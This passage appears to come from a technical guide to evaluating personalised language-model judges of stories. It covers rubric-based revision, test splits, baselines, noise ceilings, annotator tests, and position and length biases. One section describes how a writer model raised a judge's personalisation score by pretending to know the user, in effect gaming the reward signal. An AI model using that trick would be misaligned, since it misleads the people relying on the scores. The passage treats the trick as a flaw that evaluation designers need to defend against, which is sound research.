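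PARL's training could be adapted to learn a reader's taste by replacing the real text with one they chose and the imitations with texts they rejected. The filter would then keep a criterion if the chosen texts met it more often than the rejected ones. P-GenRM already does something similar for chatbot answers.

Such a rubric would need testing on further choices, because some criteria will fit a short history by luck. A criterion that has nothing to do with a reader's taste and favours either text in a pair at random has a 5.5% chance of favouring the chosen text in at least eight of ten pairs. If a model proposes ten independent criteria of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is 43%.

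### Revising stories with a personal rubric

PREFINE, the story generator for which Ueda and Takayanagi retrained PerSE, bases its rubrics on what readers liked rather than what they wrote. A language model, prompted to act as a psychologist, describes the reader using their past ratings and comments or a past choice between plots. A second prompt tells the model to play this reader and write three to five criteria. The simulated reader scores a draft from 1 to 10 on each criterion and suggests changes, then another prompt tells the model to revise the draft. The scoring and revision repeat up to seven times.

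In a printed example, the draft is about two school friends in a declining Southern town in 1951. The rubric's criteria include high stakes, characters who challenge authority and innovative storytelling. The first revision adds the threatened closure of a textile mill and has one of the friends write for an underground newspaper. It also describes the summer as unfolding "in a non-linear narrative" and ends with the characters' "autonomy and self-determination", a phrase taken from the rubric. The simulated reader's five scores all rose, with storytelling going from 5 to 8. Some of these changes improve the plot, but others only repeat the criteria and might not impress a real reader.

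Ueda and Takayanagi first evaluated PREFINE with automatic judges. For Per-DOC plots, they used their retrained PerSE, which matches annotators' real choices 63.3% of the time. PREFINE's plots won 67% of comparisons against plots from a generator with the reader's history in its prompt. They won 83% against plots from Self-Refine, which revises a draft using the six general criteria from HANNA. These percentages exclude about half of the comparisons because the judge's verdict changed when the order of the plots was swapped.

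On this dataset, the rubric mattered more than the description of the reader. PREFINE beat a version without a rubric 69% of the time, and a version that wrote its rubric directly from the reader's history, without first describing the reader, did equally well. But each history contained only one past choice, so the rubric may have helped mainly by making the feedback more specific.

On the film data, where each reader had four past reviews, the rubric made no difference to the average rating GPT-4o predicted readers would give, which was 7.49 out of 10 with and without it. Stories from the version with neither a rubric nor a description of the reader averaged 7.53.

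The best evidence for PREFINE comes from 14 graduate students who rated stories written for them. Each student first rated and commented on four film synopses. They then rated twelve stories, one from each of three methods for each of four premises:

| Method | Students' average rating |
|---|---|
| PREFINE | 7.82 |
| Self-Refine | 6.70 |
| History in the prompt | 5.39 |

PREFINE came first on all four premises. It beat the method with the history in the prompt by 2.4 points, while GPT-4o's ratings for the film data separated the same two methods by only 0.26 points. The two comparisons involved different readers and stories, but an automatic judge may miss differences that are obvious to the people it is meant to represent.

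The students' ratings are direct evidence of preference, but they don't show that the personal part of the rubric caused the improvement, because many readers would welcome high stakes and complex characters. Students who thought their rubric suited them tended to rate PREFINE's stories higher, with no clear trend for the other methods. This is only weak evidence of a personal effect, because there were just 14 students and none of them rated a story revised with someone else's rubric.

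## Testing a judge against people's own ratings

The 14 students in the PREFINE study rated stories written for them, so the researchers didn't have to rely on a model's prediction of what each student liked. A test of a personalised judge also needs ratings from the people whose preferences it is meant to predict.

### Collecting the ratings

Strangers' guesses are a poor substitute for the reviewers' own ratings, and a language model playing the reviewer only tests whether two models agree.

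Reviewers should rate texts similar to those the judge will score in use, before seeing its predictions. They should all rate some of the same texts, because several checks below compare one reviewer with others. Some reviewers should also rate a few texts twice.

### Splitting by reviewer and by text

What a test can show depends on which ratings the developer keeps out of training:

| Ratings in the test | Claim the test supports |
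|---|---|
| A random selection | The judge can fill gaps for known reviewers and known texts |
| New texts, known reviewers | The judge can score new texts for its existing reviewers |
| Known texts, unseen reviewers | The judge can serve new readers from a fixed collection |
| New texts, unseen reviewers | The judge can score new texts for new readers |

An unseen reviewer still supplies a profile when the test begins. The judge has simply never trained on that person's ratings.

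The test in the last row is the hardest and needs the most data. If a developer holds out a fifth of the reviewers and a fifth of the texts, and every reviewer has rated every text, only 4% of the ratings pair a held-out reviewer with a held-out text. Another 32% involve a held-out reviewer or a held-out text, but not both, and can be used for the two middle tests, which leaves 64% for training.

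Splitting pairs of stories at random between training and test data is a common mistake. Story A may appear with Story B in training and with Story C in the test, so the judge can learn that people like Story A and get the test pair right without assessing the writing. The developer should split the stories first and then form pairs, keeping all the stories from one premise in the same set. The developer also needs data separate from the test set for choosing prompts or settings, because the best of many test results is partly luck.

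### Four simple predictors

A reviewer's profile hasn't helped a personalised judge unless the judge predicts that reviewer's ratings better than the consensus does. The consensus is the average rating, or the majority's choice, among the other people who judged the same text. It must exclude the reviewer whose rating is being predicted, because with only three raters that person's own rating would make up a third of the average. If nobody else has rated a story, a consensus judge can supply the prediction instead.

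The reviewer-average baseline shows how much of a judge's success comes from knowing how severely each reviewer rates. For choices and categories, the equivalent baseline always predicts the reviewer's most frequent answer. PersonaJudge did not clearly beat this baseline. In a forced choice between two texts, it should be right about half the time if the developer randomises which text comes first.

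Matrix factorisation can be used when reviewers have rated overlapping sets of texts. It can capture shared tastes that the other predictors miss, so PerSE's small lead over it on film ratings was harder to achieve than its lead over an untrained model.

Adding the first two predictors together, the consensus and the reviewer average, gives another useful baseline. If other people give a story an average of 7, and a reviewer usually scores two points below other people, the combined prediction is 5, which uses no information about the reviewer's taste. A judge that beats each predictor separately, but not their combination, may have learned only which texts are good and which reviewers are harsh.

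### Pooled and within-person agreement

Suppose Reviewer A gives three stories 7, 8 and 9, and Reviewer B gives three stories 2, 3 and 4. Here are three judges' predictions for those ratings, in the same order:

| Judge | Predictions for A | Predictions for B | Pooled Pearson correlation | Correlation within each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each reviewer's mean | 8, 8, 8 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.95 | undefined |
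| Right level, wrong order | 9, 8, 7 | 4, 3, 2 | 0.81 | −1 |
| Right order, same level for both | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 0.31 | 1 |

The first judge has an almost perfect pooled correlation but can't rank any reviewer's stories. The second ranks each reviewer's stories in reverse order, yet its pooled correlation is still 0.81. The third would always choose the draft each reviewer prefers, but its pooled correlation is by far the lowest.

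This happens because most of the variation in the six ratings is between the two reviewers. Their means are five points apart, which contributes 6.25 to the variance, while the differences within each reviewer's ratings contribute only 0.67. A judge that always predicts the reviewer's mean therefore has a correlation of √(6.25/6.92), or 0.95, with the actual ratings.

A developer should therefore also report agreement within each person. The simplest method is to compute a correlation or pairwise accuracy for each reviewer and average the results. If each reviewer has only a few test ratings, a more stable method is to subtract each reviewer's mean rating from their ratings, subtract the mean prediction for that reviewer from their predictions, and compute a single correlation between the two sets of differences across all reviewers.

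If a judge gives all of a reviewer's texts the same score, the correlation for that reviewer is undefined. Many programs drop such cases from the average, which hides the judge's failure to distinguish between the texts, so the developer should count them as zero.

The other problem arises when a program computes the reviewer average for each text from all of the person's other ratings, including those in the test. For Reviewer A, this baseline would predict 8.5 for the story rated 7, 8 for the one rated 8, and 7.5 for the one rated 9. Its within-person correlation is then −1, which makes any judge look good by comparison. Computing the average from the profile alone avoids this.

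Pooled agreement still matters if the ratings themselves are useful, for example to warn a reader that they will dislike every available draft.

### Swapping profiles

A developer can test whether a judge uses information about the person by giving it another reviewer's profile and leaving everything else unchanged. If the judge's accuracy stays the same, the details specific to the original reviewer weren't improving it. PersonaJudge's accuracy fell by about three to four points in this test.

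Differences in severity can also make this test misleading. Replacing a generous reviewer's profile with a harsh one's may lower every prediction for that reviewer, which would reduce the pooled correlation even if the judge's predictions didn't depend on taste. To avoid this, the developer can measure the fall in correlation within each person, or use a replacement profile from a reviewer whose ratings have a similar average and spread.

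The borrowed profile may also describe less relevant texts. A judge predicting a rating for a ghost story will do worse with a profile full of romances, no matter whose profile it is. To avoid this, if several reviewers have rated the same profile texts, the developer can keep those texts and change only the ratings and comments. Averaging the results over several borrowed profiles reduces the effect of an unusual one.

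A third run with no profile shows whether the personal information helps. Suppose a judge is right on 62% of pairs with the reviewer's own profile, 55% with someone else's and 62% with none. The judge is responding to the profile, since the wrong one lowers its accuracy, but the right one makes it no more accurate than having no profile.

### Ratings that depart from the majority

A consensus judge and a good personalised judge give the same answer on texts where a reviewer agrees with most other people. They differ on the remaining texts, so the developer should score those separately.

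Suppose a reviewer disagrees with the majority on 20% of pairs. Predicting the majority's choice every time would be right on 80% of pairs. A personalised judge might be right on 40% of the disagreements and 85% of the other pairs, which is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 85% = 76% overall. It would be less accurate than predicting the majority's choice, even though it gets some of the disagreements right.

A judge's score on pairs where a person disagrees with the majority can only be interpreted alongside its score on the other pairs, because a program that always contradicts the majority would get every disagreement right and every other pair wrong. Even an excellent judge should score lower on the disagreements, since some of them come from slips or changes of mood that no judge can predict.

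For ratings, the developer can estimate each score from the text's average rating and the reviewer's severity, subtract that estimate from both the reviewer's actual rating and the judge's prediction, and correlate the remainders. A positive correlation means the judge can partly predict when this reviewer will like a text more or less than the estimate suggests.

How strongly other people agree also matters. *Beyond correlation* (2024) groups results by how uncertain the human labels are, because a single overall correlation can hide important errors by the judge. A reviewer who disagrees with a 19-to-1 majority tells us more about unusual taste than one who disagrees with an 11-to-9 majority.

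### The noise ceiling

People's own inconsistency limits how well any judge can match their ratings. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives this noise ceiling for correlations. Let Y be the human rating and Ŷ the best possible prediction, which is the rating a text would receive on average if people could rate it afresh many times. Y equals Ŷ plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to Ŷ. The covariance of Y and Ŷ is therefore just the variance of Ŷ, which gives:

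ceiling = √(Var(Ŷ) / Var(Y))

Two separate ratings of the same text share Ŷ but have different noise, so their correlation is Var(Ŷ)/Var(Y). This is called the reliability, and the ceiling is its square root. The ceiling is higher than the reliability because both ratings in a repeat test are noisy, whereas a perfect judge's scores have no noise.

Here is one reader who rated five stories twice, a month apart:

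| Story | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 6 |
| E | 4 | 5 |

The correlation between the columns is 0.6, so the ceiling on a judge's correlation with this reader is √0.6, or 0.77. A judge that correlates at 0.45 reaches 58% of that ceiling. It explains 0.45² = 0.20 of the variance in the reader's ratings, about a third of the 0.60 that is predictable.

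Five stories are far too few for a reliable estimate. If 30 readers each did this, the developer could subtract each reader's mean for each session and correlate all 150 pairs of ratings. With a reliability of 0.6, the 95% interval would run from about 0.49 to 0.71, which puts the ceiling between 0.70 and 0.84.

For choices, the ceiling depends on how often a reader repeats them. Suppose a reader picks the text they really prefer with probability a, the same for every pair. They make the same choice twice with probability c = a² + (1 − a)², which gives:

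a = (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2

A reader who repeats 82% of choices therefore has a ceiling of 90%. But readers are usually surer about some pairs than others, and the formula then overestimates the ceiling. A reader who is certain about half the pairs and picks at random on the rest will repeat 75% of choices. No judge can be right on more than 75% of the pairs either, although the formula gives 85%. The true ceiling lies between the repeat rate and the formula's result.

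Most published noise ceilings are estimated from disagreement between people, not from repeat ratings by the same person. Cumlin estimates the noise from the spread of different people's ratings of each item, and recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. He knew of no public dataset in which the same people had rated items twice, so he checked the method by splitting the raters in each of four datasets into halves and comparing the predicted correlation between the halves with the actual one. For film ratings, both correlations were 0.73. The worst case was speech recordings, where the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the actual one was 0.30.

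This version gives the right ceiling for a consensus judge that predicts the average rating. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives the same relationship in terms of n, the number of ratings per item:

ceiling = √(V / (V + D/n))

V is the variance of the items' true average ratings, and D is the average variance among people rating the same item. With V = 1 and D = 2, the ceiling on a judge's correlation with the average human rating is 0.58 for one rating per item, 0.77 for three and 0.95 for twenty. Part of D comes from differences in people's taste and severity, which a personalised judge can predict, so its correlation with individual ratings can exceed 0.58. A personalised judge's own ceiling can be estimated only from repeat ratings by the same people.

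A ceiling, the highest correlation a judge could reach given the noise in people's ratings, helps to separate a weak judge from unreliable data. Cumlin tested a program that predicts how people rate the sound quality of speech. The correlation between its predictions and people's ratings fell from 0.87 on all the recordings to 0.39 on those with bursts of distortion. The ceiling fell only from 0.95 to 0.70, so noisy ratings explain some of the drop and the program's own errors explain the rest.

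### How many ratings a test needs

If a judge is right on 60% of 200 pairs, its accuracy has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is about ±7 points, from 53% to 67%. Narrowing it to ±3 points would take about 1,000 pairs.

These figures assume that every pair is independent evidence, but a judge that suits a particular reader tends to be right on many of that reader's pairs. If each reader supplies m pairs and the results for one reader have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of:

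1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.1, 200 pairs from 40 readers give an interval of ±8 points. The same number of pairs from ten readers gives ±12, so the test could not show that a judge with 60% accuracy is better than guessing. For a claim about new readers, adding readers is usually more useful than adding pairs from the same readers.

A developer can account for this with a bootstrap over reviewers. A program draws reviewers at random with replacement, recalculates the accuracy using all of each drawn reviewer's ratings, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This also accounts for the overlap between pairs made from the same ratings. Treating those pairs as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

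When two judges score the same pairs, the difference in their accuracy comes only from the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose their accuracies on 200 pairs are 60% and 55%. If the better judge alone is right on 30 pairs and the other alone on 20, the five-point difference has a margin of error of ±7 points and could be chance. If the counts are 15 and 5, the margin is about ±4 points and the difference is probably real. Developers should therefore report an interval for the difference as well as for each judge's accuracy.

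### The alternative annotator test

A comparison with people can also show whether a judge is accurate enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a test of whether a judge can replace a member of a panel of human annotators. It needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 texts are often enough:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each text, measure how closely that person's answer matches the remaining annotators' answers, and do the same for the judge's answer.
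2. Find the share of texts on which the judge matches at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person matches at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is greater than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the lower cost of the judge, and the researchers suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
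4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge matches better on 25 of 100 texts, the annotator on 20, and they tie on 55. Counting ties for both, the judge does at least as well on 80% of the texts and the annotator on 75%. A five-point lead could easily be chance (p = 0.23). But with ε at 0.1, the judge only has to be less than ten points behind, and the evidence for that is much stronger (p = 0.01 before the correction).

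Calderon and colleagues tried the procedure on ten datasets with six language models. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The results varied by task and even by question, so passing on one kind of text doesn't mean a model will pass on another.

In its standard form, this test is unsuitable for a personalised judge. The researchers prove that the best possible judge under their rules always gives the majority's answer or the average rating. A judge that perfectly predicted a reader with unusual taste would match the other annotators no better than that reader does, and a judge that predicted the consensus would score higher.

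Calderon and colleagues also describe a variant for cases with one trusted expert, which tests whether the judge or non-experts come closer to the expert's answers. A developer can treat the reviewer as the expert and test whether the judge predicts this reviewer's ratings better than other people do. Other readers' own ratings are an easy standard to beat, because those readers were giving their own opinions, not predicting the reviewer's. Guesses from people who have read the same profile as the judge would be a harder and fairer standard.

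The original test requires the same annotators to rate many of the same texts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly samples texts and three human answers for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's answer. It measures agreement among the three before and after the replacement, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By default, the judge passes if disagreement grows by no more than 10%, with 95% confidence. For example, if people's agreement is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60 and may grow by 0.06, so agreement may fall as low as 0.34.

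Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 if each model used its best prompting method. In simulations, a judge that followed the smaller of two groups rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test separately within each group when the judge should represent all of them. Testing within a group also suits a group judge, if at least three group members have rated each text.

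Passing the test means little if people barely agree, because the margin grows with disagreement. A simulated judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. HANNA's single-rater reliability, a similar measure, was below 0.2 for three of its six criteria, so ratings of stories may often fall short of that threshold.

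### When several ratings are defensible

All these tests treat a person's answer as the only right one, but someone who gives an ending 6 out of 10 might have been just as happy to give it a 7. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem indeterminacy. It compares forced choice, where a rater must pick one answer, with response sets, where the rater marks every answer they consider reasonable.

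Suppose we ask 100 readers whether a story's ending is satisfying. Forty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 40 would accept either. If those last 40 pick "no" when forced to choose, "no" wins by 60 to 40. If they pick "yes", "yes" wins by 80 to 20. The readers' opinions are the same in both cases. In the first case, the majority vote would count a judge's "yes" as wrong, although 80 readers find that answer reasonable and only 60 would accept "no".

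The problem is worse when people and models tend to choose differently between two reasonable answers. A model may usually say "yes" where people usually say "no". A test based on forced choices then penalises the model for this difference and may favour a judge whose assessments are further from people's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the paper, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected by response sets.

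The simplest remedy is to give raters an option for every case, including "either is reasonable". In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three without it. If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's probability for each answer with the share of people who gave it, instead of checking whether the judge matches the majority.

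For a personalised judge, one reader's response set matters more than a crowd's. A reader could give a rating and then mark any others they would also stand by, and the judge's prediction would count as correct if it matched any of these ratings. Always predicting 6 would also often be correct by this measure, so the simple predictors need to be scored the same way.

### One judge and two panels

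Whose ratings a developer uses can change the result completely. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested language-model judges on SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. These are the ranges of the Pearson correlations across the four qualities:

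| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge with the experts' average | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Judge with the crowdworkers' average | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts' average with the crowdworkers' average | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker with the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The judge was Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest, which has half a billion parameters, to 0.55 for the largest. The average correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05. A noise ceiling does not reveal this, because the crowdworkers' average ratings are reliable enough to give a ceiling of about 0.91.

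Narayanan does not identify the cause. The two panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second round. Professionals and crowdworkers have also ranked systems differently in translation research. The panels may therefore really differ, but such differences don't easily explain what is odd about the crowdworkers' results.

The crowdworkers agreed with one another about the summaries, but their average ratings of the 16 systems differed no more than chance would predict. The experts and the judge both found clear differences between the systems. Most of what the crowdworkers agreed on must concern individual summaries, because over 80% of the variation in the summaries' average ratings is reliable, and which article was summarised explains only 11% to 16% of the variation, when chance alone would give about 6%. This is evidence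 against Narayanan's suggestion that the crowdworkers responded to something shared by all the summaries of an article.

This pattern would appear if the released data attached each set of five crowd ratings to the wrong summary of the same article. The five workers would still agree with one another, because each set would stay intact. Differences between articles would remain, but differences between systems and almost all agreement with the experts would disappear. The mismatch would have to vary from article to article, because swapping the systems' names in the same way for every article would preserve the differences between their averages.

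Narayanan's checks could not detect such an error. They confirm the number of ratings, their range and the published level of agreement within each panel, none of which would change if whole sets of ratings moved. The error would also have to predate the copy Narayanan used, because SummEval also reported almost no correlation between the panels. Such a mistake would be easy to make because the dataset's identifier names only the article and is the same for all 16 of its summaries.

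None of this proves that the records are wrong, and the cause remains unknown. A new panel of five crowdworkers could settle whether they are wrong by rating about 100 of the summaries under the original instructions. If the old records are correct and the new workers are similar to the old ones, the two panels' average ratings should correlate at about 0.8. A correlation near zero would point to mismatched records. Developers can check for mismatches in their own data by including a few obviously damaged texts and confirming that those texts have low ratings in the records.

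## Checking that the score reflects the person and not general quality

A judge can agree with a reader's ratings without using any information about that reader. Most people prefer a coherent story to a muddled one, so a judge that rewards coherence will agree with most readers. Longer texts and texts in a familiar style often win too. Suppose one text is plainly better in 60 of 100 test pairs and the reader always chooses it, while the other 40 pairs depend on taste. A judge that picks the better text in the first 60 pairs and chooses at random in the other 40 will match the reader on 60 + 20 = 80 pairs on average, and that 80% accuracy could be mistaken for good personalisation.

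### Pairs built around one person's criteria

One remedy is to test the judge on pairs of answers of equal quality. *Personalized RewardBench* uses 2,830 questions about entertainment, lifestyle and society, each from a different person and with about five criteria for what that person wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that avoided them. A judge is right if it prefers the answer that met them.

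The researchers gave most judges no information about the person. If the two answers differed only in personal fit, such a judge would be right about half the time. Gemini 3 Flash, one of these judges, was right on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. Its best result, 75.94%, is the paper's top score, so a consensus judge did best on a test of personalisation.

The paper attributes this to an overlap between personal and general preferences. One person's criteria, for example, included advice on communicating with a supervisor, which many people with a problem at work would find useful. When Gemini was given the criteria, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. But Gemini had also written the answers from those criteria, so this mainly confirms that the answers fit them.

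Style also partly predicts which answer is right. A simple program given only how often an answer used 150 common words, such as "the" and "of", told the two kinds of answer apart with 61% to 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers nevertheless count this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut. Their other check is more reassuring, because the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 points after a language model paraphrased every answer, so those models were not relying on particular wording.

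Adding the person's past questions to the prompt made the judges less accurate. General reward models have learned to score an answer to a question, not to infer what someone wants from their old posts. The researchers trained a separate module to read the past questions and infer criteria for the current one. With these criteria, the judges recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no profile. With fine-tuning, a persona based on the user's history improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons across five methods and three subjects for an 8-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 of 15 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

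One weakness of the benchmark is that the answers were not equal in quality. Annotators scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the rejected answers scored lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness in all three subjects. The largest gap was in helpfulness on society questions, where the rejected answers averaged 4.30 and the chosen ones 4.97. The gap on the personal criteria was much larger (about 1.5 against 4.9), and annotators may have found an answer less helpful because it missed what the person wanted. Still, a small but consistent difference in quality is enough for a judge to do much better than guessing.

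The existing ratings could be used to check how much this matters. Accuracy on only the pairs where both answers got full marks for helpfulness would be a better measure of personalisation. If annotators used whole numbers, the averages imply that there are at least about 1,000 such pairs.

*PersonaFeedback* (2025), an earlier benchmark, has a similar problem because its weaker answers come from a prompt to make them less personalised or less helpful. *Less Is Personal* (2026) separated personal fit from general quality by asking people separately whether a text did its task, whether it matched the user's style and which text they preferred overall.

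The evidence that the benchmark predicts how well a judge works in use is also weak. The researchers had six reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, and used each model to train a writer. The benchmark's ranking of the six had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking at picking answers and 0.37 with their ranking at training writers. An older benchmark's correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14, but with only six models a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the benchmark came second at both tasks, and leaving it out would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90. A language model graded both tasks, so the results don't show what the users would have preferred either.

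### The same judge with and without a profile

Real choices avoid the problem of artificial pairs, but they still reflect both general quality and personal taste. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 800 choices that users of a Chinese chatbot had made between two answers. Each profile contained seven broad facts about the user, such as age group, region and tendency to dislike answers. The best judge correctly predicted 76.9% of the choices without a profile and 81.9% with one.

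Most of the gain came from pairs where the better answer matched the user's preferred style. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 62% to 76%. The profile made no difference on pairs that depended on recognising the user's mood or underlying need, because the conversation already showed these. Human annotators, who apparently did not see the profiles, were right on 82.7% of all pairs, so most of the choices evidently reflect qualities that a stranger can recognise.

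A judge's choices may also change because the prompt contains a profile, regardless of what the profile says. In another experiment, Hong and colleagues compared answers from chatbots that had seen a user's profile with answers from chatbots that had not. A judge without the profile preferred the unpersonalised answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 54.8% for a judge with the true profile. Scrambling the profile removed only 57% of this 7.7-point difference. The remaining 3.3 points or so therefore came from having any profile in the prompt, so a developer needs to swap profiles as well as remove them.

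*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) had three reward models score the same answers with different descriptions of the user. The description changed all three models' scores substantially, but one model raised its scores most for a distressed, vulnerable user, while another lowered its scores most for that same user. At least one of the two must be wrong about what such a person wants.

### A writer that pretends to know the reader

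Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, showed how easily a writer can raise a personalisation score without knowing anything about the user. They had Qwen3.5-27B answer 100 prompts, sometimes with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Writer | Overall quality | Personalisation, judge has no user description | Personalisation, judge has a user description | Balanced score |
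|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 5.52 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, acts as if it knows the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 1.78 | 5.42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, writes warmly | 7.62 | 3.92 | 1.10 | 5.48 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 0.68 | 5.40 |

Pretending to know the user raised the personalisation score by 369%, even though overall quality fell. Giving the judge a description of a user reduced the effect, but the score still more than doubled. (Some averages are below the scale's minimum of 1, so the judge probably gave some zeros.) The smaller model also got lower personalisation scores than the larger one, although neither had any information about the user, so the judge was partly rating general quality.

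Even without such tricks, language models are poor at rating personalisation. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), scores from trained reward models and from stronger general judges, such as GPT-5.4, correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.3.

Spohn and colleagues propose the balanced score in the table as the remedy. The judge rates how strongly an answer follows each of ten style principles, such as being casual or elaborate, instead of rating how personal the answer is. A coin toss then decides whether each principle is wanted. The rating stays the same if the principle is wanted and is subtracted from 11 if it isn't, so a 9 for an unwanted principle becomes a 2.

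Suppose a writer ignores the user and always produces text that the judge rates 9 for casual and 7 for elaborate. With two principles, there are four equally likely users:

| What the user wants | Casual | Elaborate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual and elaborate | 9 | 7 | 8.0 |
| Casual and not elaborate | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Not casual but elaborate | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Neither | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |

The average over the four users is 5.5, the middle of the scale. A biased judge would give the same average. If it rated the text 10 for casual instead of 9, the averages would rise by half a point for the first two users and fall by half a point for the other two. A writer that adapts to each user can score higher. If its text gets 8 on every principle the user wants and 3 on every principle the user doesn't want, its average is 8 for all four users.

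The full benchmark uses simulated users and a scale centred on zero. Each user has a writing style, such as enthusiastic, and a hidden random rule links that style to a preference, such as for persuasive answers. The rules change in every run, so a model can't succeed by relying on stereotypes. The reward for an answer is the sum, over all principles, of the user's preference multiplied by the judge's rating. If a model ignores the user, the judge's ratings of its answers are independent of the user's preferences, which average zero over the random rules. Its expected reward is therefore zero, whatever the judge's biases.

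This guarantee makes the test less realistic. Real tastes are not random, and someone who writes casually may well like casual answers, but a system gets no credit here for sensibly using such a pattern. The users are also simulated, and their preferences cover only styles that the researchers chose in advance.

A developer can apply the same idea to a personalised judge with real readers. For each pair of texts, they find one reader who chose Text A and another who chose Text B. A judge that ignores the profiles will be right for exactly one of them and score 50%, regardless of any bias towards long or polished prose. Accuracy reliably above 50% must come from the profiles.

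### Position

Judges that compare two texts often favour one because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to name a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge.

Judges also differ in which position they favour. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judges, reports an average preference for the first text on every criterion. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the texts for 908 pairs, and in 794 of these it chose the second text both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order for only 142 pairs, and its preference was much weaker.

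Running every pair in both orders shows whether the judge favours a position. If it picks the same position both times, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. A judge that does this on 40% of pairs, and is right on 75% of the rest, has an accuracy of 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50% = 65% when the order is random. If a judge can answer "equal", the pairs it calls equal in both orders should be counted separately from those it calls equal in only one, because only the former are consistent.

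Hong and colleagues average the two results:

P(A preferred) = (p_AB + 1 − p_BA) / 2

Here p_AB is the probability that the judge prefers A when A comes first, and p_BA is the probability that it prefers B when B comes first. If these are 0.8 and 0.7, the average probability of preferring A is (0.8 + (1 − 0.7))/2 = 0.55, so the judge barely distinguishes the texts. The average position bias can be small even when such cases occur. In a pilot study, Hong and colleagues measured an average bias of only 0.028, yet swapping the order changed 9.3% of verdicts.

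Judges that score one text at a time have a related bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that their scores depend on the order of the possible scores and the order of the criteria in the rubric. Developers can rotate both orders and average the results.

### Length

A judge's preference for longer text is harder to assess because readers often share it. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two texts was the one designed to be better in 99.3% of cases, while people identified that text in only 66.9%. Any test should therefore include word count among its simple predictors.

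A judge's preference for longer answers has to be compared with people's. In PRIMEAPE, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B slightly less. When people called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simple measure:

length bias = accuracy when people preferred the longer text − accuracy when they preferred the shorter one

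A judge that is right on 80% of pairs where the reader chose the longer text and 50% of pairs where the reader chose the shorter one has a length bias of 30 points. For a personalised judge, the developer should also compare how often each reader chose the longer text with how often the judge did so for that reader. If readers differ widely but the judge favours longer texts equally for all of them, its choices reflect its own length bias rather than their preferences.

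The Bradley–Terry model can include the difference in length as an extra term, which separates the effect of length from the rest of the score. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses this kind of adjustment when comparing models. Removing the effect of length entirely would be a mistake if some readers really like long stories. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that recent reward models can overcorrect and penalise length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can make a model rely more on another, so developers should repeat all the checks after a correction.

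### Predictable writing

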